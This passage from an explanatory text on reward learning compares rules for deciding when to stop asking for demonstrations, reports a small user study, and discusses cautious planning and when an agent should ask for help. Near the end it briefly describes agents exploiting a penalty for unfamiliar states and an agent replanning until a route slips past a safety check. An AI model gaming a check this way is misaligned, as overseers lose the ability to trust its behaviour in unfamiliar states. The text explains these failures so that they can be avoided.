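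They compared this bound with a stable-policy rule and with a rule that stopped once the policy matched held-out demonstrations. In simulated grids and driving tasks, the bound's decisions to stop were almost always right, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The stable-policy rule needed few demonstrations there but was wrong much more often. Eleven people then taught two tasks and rated the final policies from 1 to 5, without knowing which rule was in use:

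| Rule | States demonstrated, grid | Rating, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Rating, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Stable policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The reduction in the number of demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in rating were not. In the simulations, the demonstrations started in states drawn evenly from the whole environment, so those tests don't show how the bound behaves when the data is missing an entire region.

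The bound can cover new starting states if the learner calculates it separately for each one. At B, with H1 and H2 equally likely, the bound on regret would be large, so the learner would keep asking. Like PAC-EIG's guarantee, the bound still depends on the candidate rewards and on the model of the person's errors.

A stable policy is weaker evidence, because the learner may be asking uninformative questions. Even a good question can leave the policy unchanged after one answer and change it after two, as the example with unreliable answers showed. Checking whether the policy has stabilized takes little work, and a stable policy is most useful as a reason to ask elsewhere.

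ReQueST stops asking when the person is satisfied, and her judgment doesn't depend on the candidate set. If she sees the robot cross bare earth, she can object even though the learner has no feature for "planted". But Trinh and colleagues doubt that people can judge a policy or a reward by inspection, and she can object only to what someone shows her. A sensible way to combine the two checks is to ask until the bound is low at every listed start, then show her the fresh agent running from the held-out starts. If the agent fails there and the learner asks about those starts, they become training data, so the next test needs new held-out starts.

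### States that no question or test reached

Gleave and colleagues observe that any black-box test of a reward, including a training run, can predict behaviour only on the transitions it visited. In states the test did not visit, the agent needs a way to act on incomplete knowledge.

Cautious planning subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the estimated return of each option. A wide enough margin for T leads the agent to take the long route from B, as worst-case planning did in inverse reward design. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why this works better than trusting the estimates. Among many options, one with little data can look best by chance. If the margins are wide enough, caution loses at most the amount by which it undervalues the best option, so the data need to cover only one good option well.

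The same caution fixes the example in which one wrong answer misled the learner. The many comparisons measured the helpful feature accurately, so the best option, which has only that feature, needs almost no margin. For language models, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a cautious way to choose among sampled responses. The method draws at random from the responses that score above a threshold, favouring higher scores, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. This limits the effect of a single inflated score.

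If every route from B crosses something unfamiliar, the margins may be equally wide, in which case caution won't help the learner choose a route. Caution also fails when the learner is confidently wrong about T, since it then applies no margin. Worst-case planning has the same problem because it considers only rewards that the posterior includes.

The agent can also ask during use, when it knows where it is. In the earlier example, the answer about T was worth 0.008 points per episode when B was a rare start, but it is worth 0.8 points once the agent is at B. The agent should then ask if the penalty for interrupting is less than 0.8 points. A larger penalty is justified if the agent expects to start at B again.

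That calculation fails when the agent is wrongly certain of H2, because it then assigns no value to asking. The agent needs a separate trigger for questions, such as a check for whether its chosen route enters a state unlike any in the training data. It should run this check after planning and ask a question if the route fails. If it instead replanned until a route passed, it would be searching for routes that the check wrongly accepts, much as Tien and colleagues' agents exploited a penalty for unfamiliar states.

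Asking also takes time. A robot can wait for an answer at the edge of a lawn, but a car that is already skidding can't, so its designer has to choose a fallback action in advance.
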